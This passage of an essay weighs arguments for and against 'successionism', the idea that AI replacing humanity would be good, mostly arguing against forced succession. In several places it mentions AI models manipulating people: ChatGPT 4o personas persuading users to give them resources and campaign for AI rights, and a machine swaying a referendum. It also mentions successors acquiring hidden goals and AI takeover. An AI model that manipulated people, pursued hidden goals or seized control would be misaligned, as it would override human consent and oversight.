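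The best reply came from a commenter, who said it was bad form to psychologise opponents before answering their arguments and that somebody could write much the same essay about AI safety. This criticism is fair, because people who work on AI safety can also see themselves as heroes, and their belief in the danger makes their work seem important. Kulveit conceded that he could have used several ideologies as examples instead of one. He had also said at the start that he wouldn't examine whether successionist claims were true. His explanation gives people who find succession comforting a reason to check their reasoning carefully, but a belief held because it is comforting can still be true.

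Kulveit puts his direct objections in an appendix, and they belong to an older dispute about whether succession would be good.

### Species bias

In 2015 Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, accused Elon Musk of being a "speciesist" for favouring humans over digital minds. The word implies that preferring one's own species is like racism. If a machine can suffer, its suffering matters, and ignoring that suffering because the machine is made of silicon seems arbitrary. Kulveit accepts much of this. He thinks that flatly denying AI any moral status is unsound, and that the denial will be harder to sustain when AIs can argue for themselves.

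But giving digital minds equal consideration doesn't require humans to let them take our place. A family can regard its neighbours as equals without giving them the house. Killing eight billion people who want to live would be wrong even by a standard that ignored species. To justify it, somebody would have to argue that the successors' lives were good or numerous enough to outweigh the deaths. The same reasoning would allow a better group of humans to replace the present ones, and very few people would accept that.

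Another response is to admit the preference for one's own kind and defend it, as Nina Panickssery does in *Why I am not a successionist*. Parents care more about their own children than about strangers' children, and hardly anyone calls this a prejudice. But people do condemn a preference for one's own race, so a defender has to explain why loyalty to a species is more like loyalty to a family than to a race. One possible reason is that humans depend on one another and share projects that they hope their descendants will continue. This wouldn't excuse cruelty to conscious machines, any more than loving your children excuses harming someone else's. If conscious machines came to share those projects, the reason would start to apply to them too.

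### Evolution as a guide

Some people welcome succession because they see it as part of a natural process. *A case against successionism for galaxy brain gavin* defines successionism as the view that it is acceptable for AI to destroy civilisation because "it's just the next step in evolution". The e/acc writers appeal similarly to thermodynamics.

In the eighteenth century, the philosopher David Hume complained that writers on morality move from what is the case to what ought to be the case without explaining how. Evolution produced smallpox as well as people, and doctors were right to eradicate smallpox, so something isn't good just because evolution produced it. The argument from evolution is also self-defeating. If whatever evolution produces is good, then so is people's strong wish to survive, and fighting the machines would be as much a part of evolution as building them.

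A more careful supporter of e/acc could say that intelligence and growth are good for their own sake, and that physics only shows how to get more of them. That would avoid Hume's complaint. But the moral case would then rest entirely on the claim that intelligence and growth are good, and the physics would give people who value something else, such as friendship or justice, no reason to agree. Borretti, in *On Inevitability*, dismisses as preposterous the related idea that humanity has a purpose and fulfils it by building a superintelligence and dying off.

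Even if greater minds were the next step in evolution and a very good one, it wouldn't follow that people had to die out. The essay on Gavin, an imaginary successionist with a "galaxy brain", asks why he and his friends couldn't achieve succession by controlling everything and leaving humans alive. The essay treats this as a weaker form of successionism and puts Hinton's maternal AI in the same category, because people would survive under the machines' authority. Someone could approve of that and still be horrified by extinction.

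### Whether there would be anyone there

A successor that wasn't conscious couldn't enjoy the future, and a conscious one might still care nothing for humour, love, fairness or anything else that people would want to survive them. Kulveit argues that since nobody properly understands consciousness or value, replacing humanity might permanently destroy things that people haven't yet understood.

Sutton himself, in his interview with Patel, gave a reason to doubt that a good successor would stay good. An AI might send out copies of itself to learn about different subjects and then absorb what they learned. Sutton warned that this material could contain viruses or hidden goals, and that you could "lose your mind this way". If so, a successor that people had studied thoroughly and approved of might become quite different soon after they handed it the future.

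Uncertainty about the successor doesn't by itself rule out replacing humanity. Suppose there is a 20% chance that it would be conscious and share enough of what people value. Replacement would then have a higher expected value if the successor's future would be more than five times as good as the human one, and some successionists think it would be vastly better than that. But they should be willing to wait, because if the future might last a billion years, taking a century to find out more would use up only a ten-millionth of it.

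Successionists can answer that waiting has a bigger cost, because humans might destroy themselves before they had any successor. At a risk of 0.1% a year, the chance of this over a century would be

$$1-0.999^{100}\approx 9.5\%$$

A century's delay would therefore reduce the expected value by nearly a tenth, which is a much better argument for hurrying. It still isn't enough to justify replacing people with the first superintelligence available. The delay would be worthwhile if research raised the chance of a good successor from 20% to a little over 22%, since 90.5% of 22.1% is about 20%. So little is now known about consciousness in machines that a century of work might well achieve that. The conclusion would be reversed if the risk of self-destruction were much higher, or if researchers learned nothing.

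### Consent

Most people have never agreed to be replaced. Kulveit writes, "Most humans want their children to inherit the future", and expects that anyone trying to bring about succession would have to use force or trickery.

Successionists can point out that nobody asked people's permission for the Industrial Revolution, and that every generation gives way to the next whether it likes it or not. But parents usually choose to have children, help to shape them, and don't have to die to make room for them. The Industrial Revolution is a poor model for how to treat people, because it imposed great changes on them without their agreement and many suffered badly. Even so, later generations were still able to pass factory laws and repair some of the damage.

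Kulveit goes further and says that people alive today have no right to choose extinction on behalf of all future humans, or to betray the ancestors who struggled to get them here. The appeal to ancestors is weak, because many of them would have been appalled by religious freedom or votes for women, and nobody needs their permission for either. The appeal to future humans has the same difficulty as Bentham's Bulldog's appeal to future digital minds in the essay for Forethought. Neither group exists yet, and the decision will determine which of them ever does. People who are already alive and can be asked have the clearest claim.

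Asking people whether to hand over the future to a machine would be hard to do reliably, because the machine could sway them. Kulveit notes that some personas of ChatGPT 4o have already persuaded people to give them resources and campaign for AI rights, without showing much progress in moral philosophy. If a much more persuasive machine won a referendum on this, the result might show only how persuasive it was. A trustworthy vote would have to take place before the machine could campaign.

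A commenter on *Why I am not a successionist* suggests that much of the disagreement may be about speed. People differ in how much consensus they want before society chooses between genetic changes, uploaded minds and AI, and in how far anyone should be able to lag behind and still live a nice life. If so, politicians could handle part of the dispute in familiar ways, by slowing the changes down or paying to support people who wanted to wait. Neither would help with extinction, because nobody would be left to lag behind.

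### Patel's question to Sutton

In the interview, Sutton said he was open to change because he thought the present state of the world was bad. Patel answered that the Industrial Revolution and the Bolshevik Revolution were both change. A Russian in the early 1900s might have been right that the tsar was governing badly, but Patel would still have wanted to know "what kind of change you wanted before signing on the dotted line". He felt the same way about AI, and wanted to steer it towards changes that would be good for people.

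Sutton agreed that people should try to make the future good, but he warned them against feeling entitled to have things go well forever because they were here first. He questioned how much control one species on one planet ought to have. He thought it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future follow one's own wishes, because other people have different wishes and this will lead to conflict. He suggested that people would do better to work towards goals in their own lives and families, which they can control much more easily.

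This is partly right. If people in 1700 had been able to fix the values of all later generations, they might have made slavery permanent. But the same worry applies at least as strongly to the people who build a superintelligence, since they would be imposing their choice on everyone else. Nor can people look after their families and ignore the larger question, because whether their children grow up could depend on what a superintelligence does.

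Patel also asked for less than detailed control. In his comparison with bringing up children, it would be wrong to decide that your son must become president, but reasonable to teach him to be honest and to refuse to do harm. Sutton replied that children will always develop values that seem strange to their parents and grandparents. This is true, but it doesn't answer Patel, because parents who expect this still try to bring their children up well. Sutton also sets a condition on the change he would welcome, since he wants it to be voluntary.

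Kulveit thinks successionists often defend the modest claim that some kind of succession might one day be desirable, but then rely on the much stronger claim that the kind likely to happen if people do nothing would be good. Someone could accept the modest claim and still give Patel's answer to the stronger one.

Kulveit would rather see humans become wiser, as individuals and as societies, before they decide whether to hand anything over to AI. The obvious objection is that AI is improving far faster than people are, so his plan depends on slowing it down. If nobody can slow it down, people will lose a valuable chance to make the decision well. The fact that nobody could stop the AI that took over would not make that AI any better.
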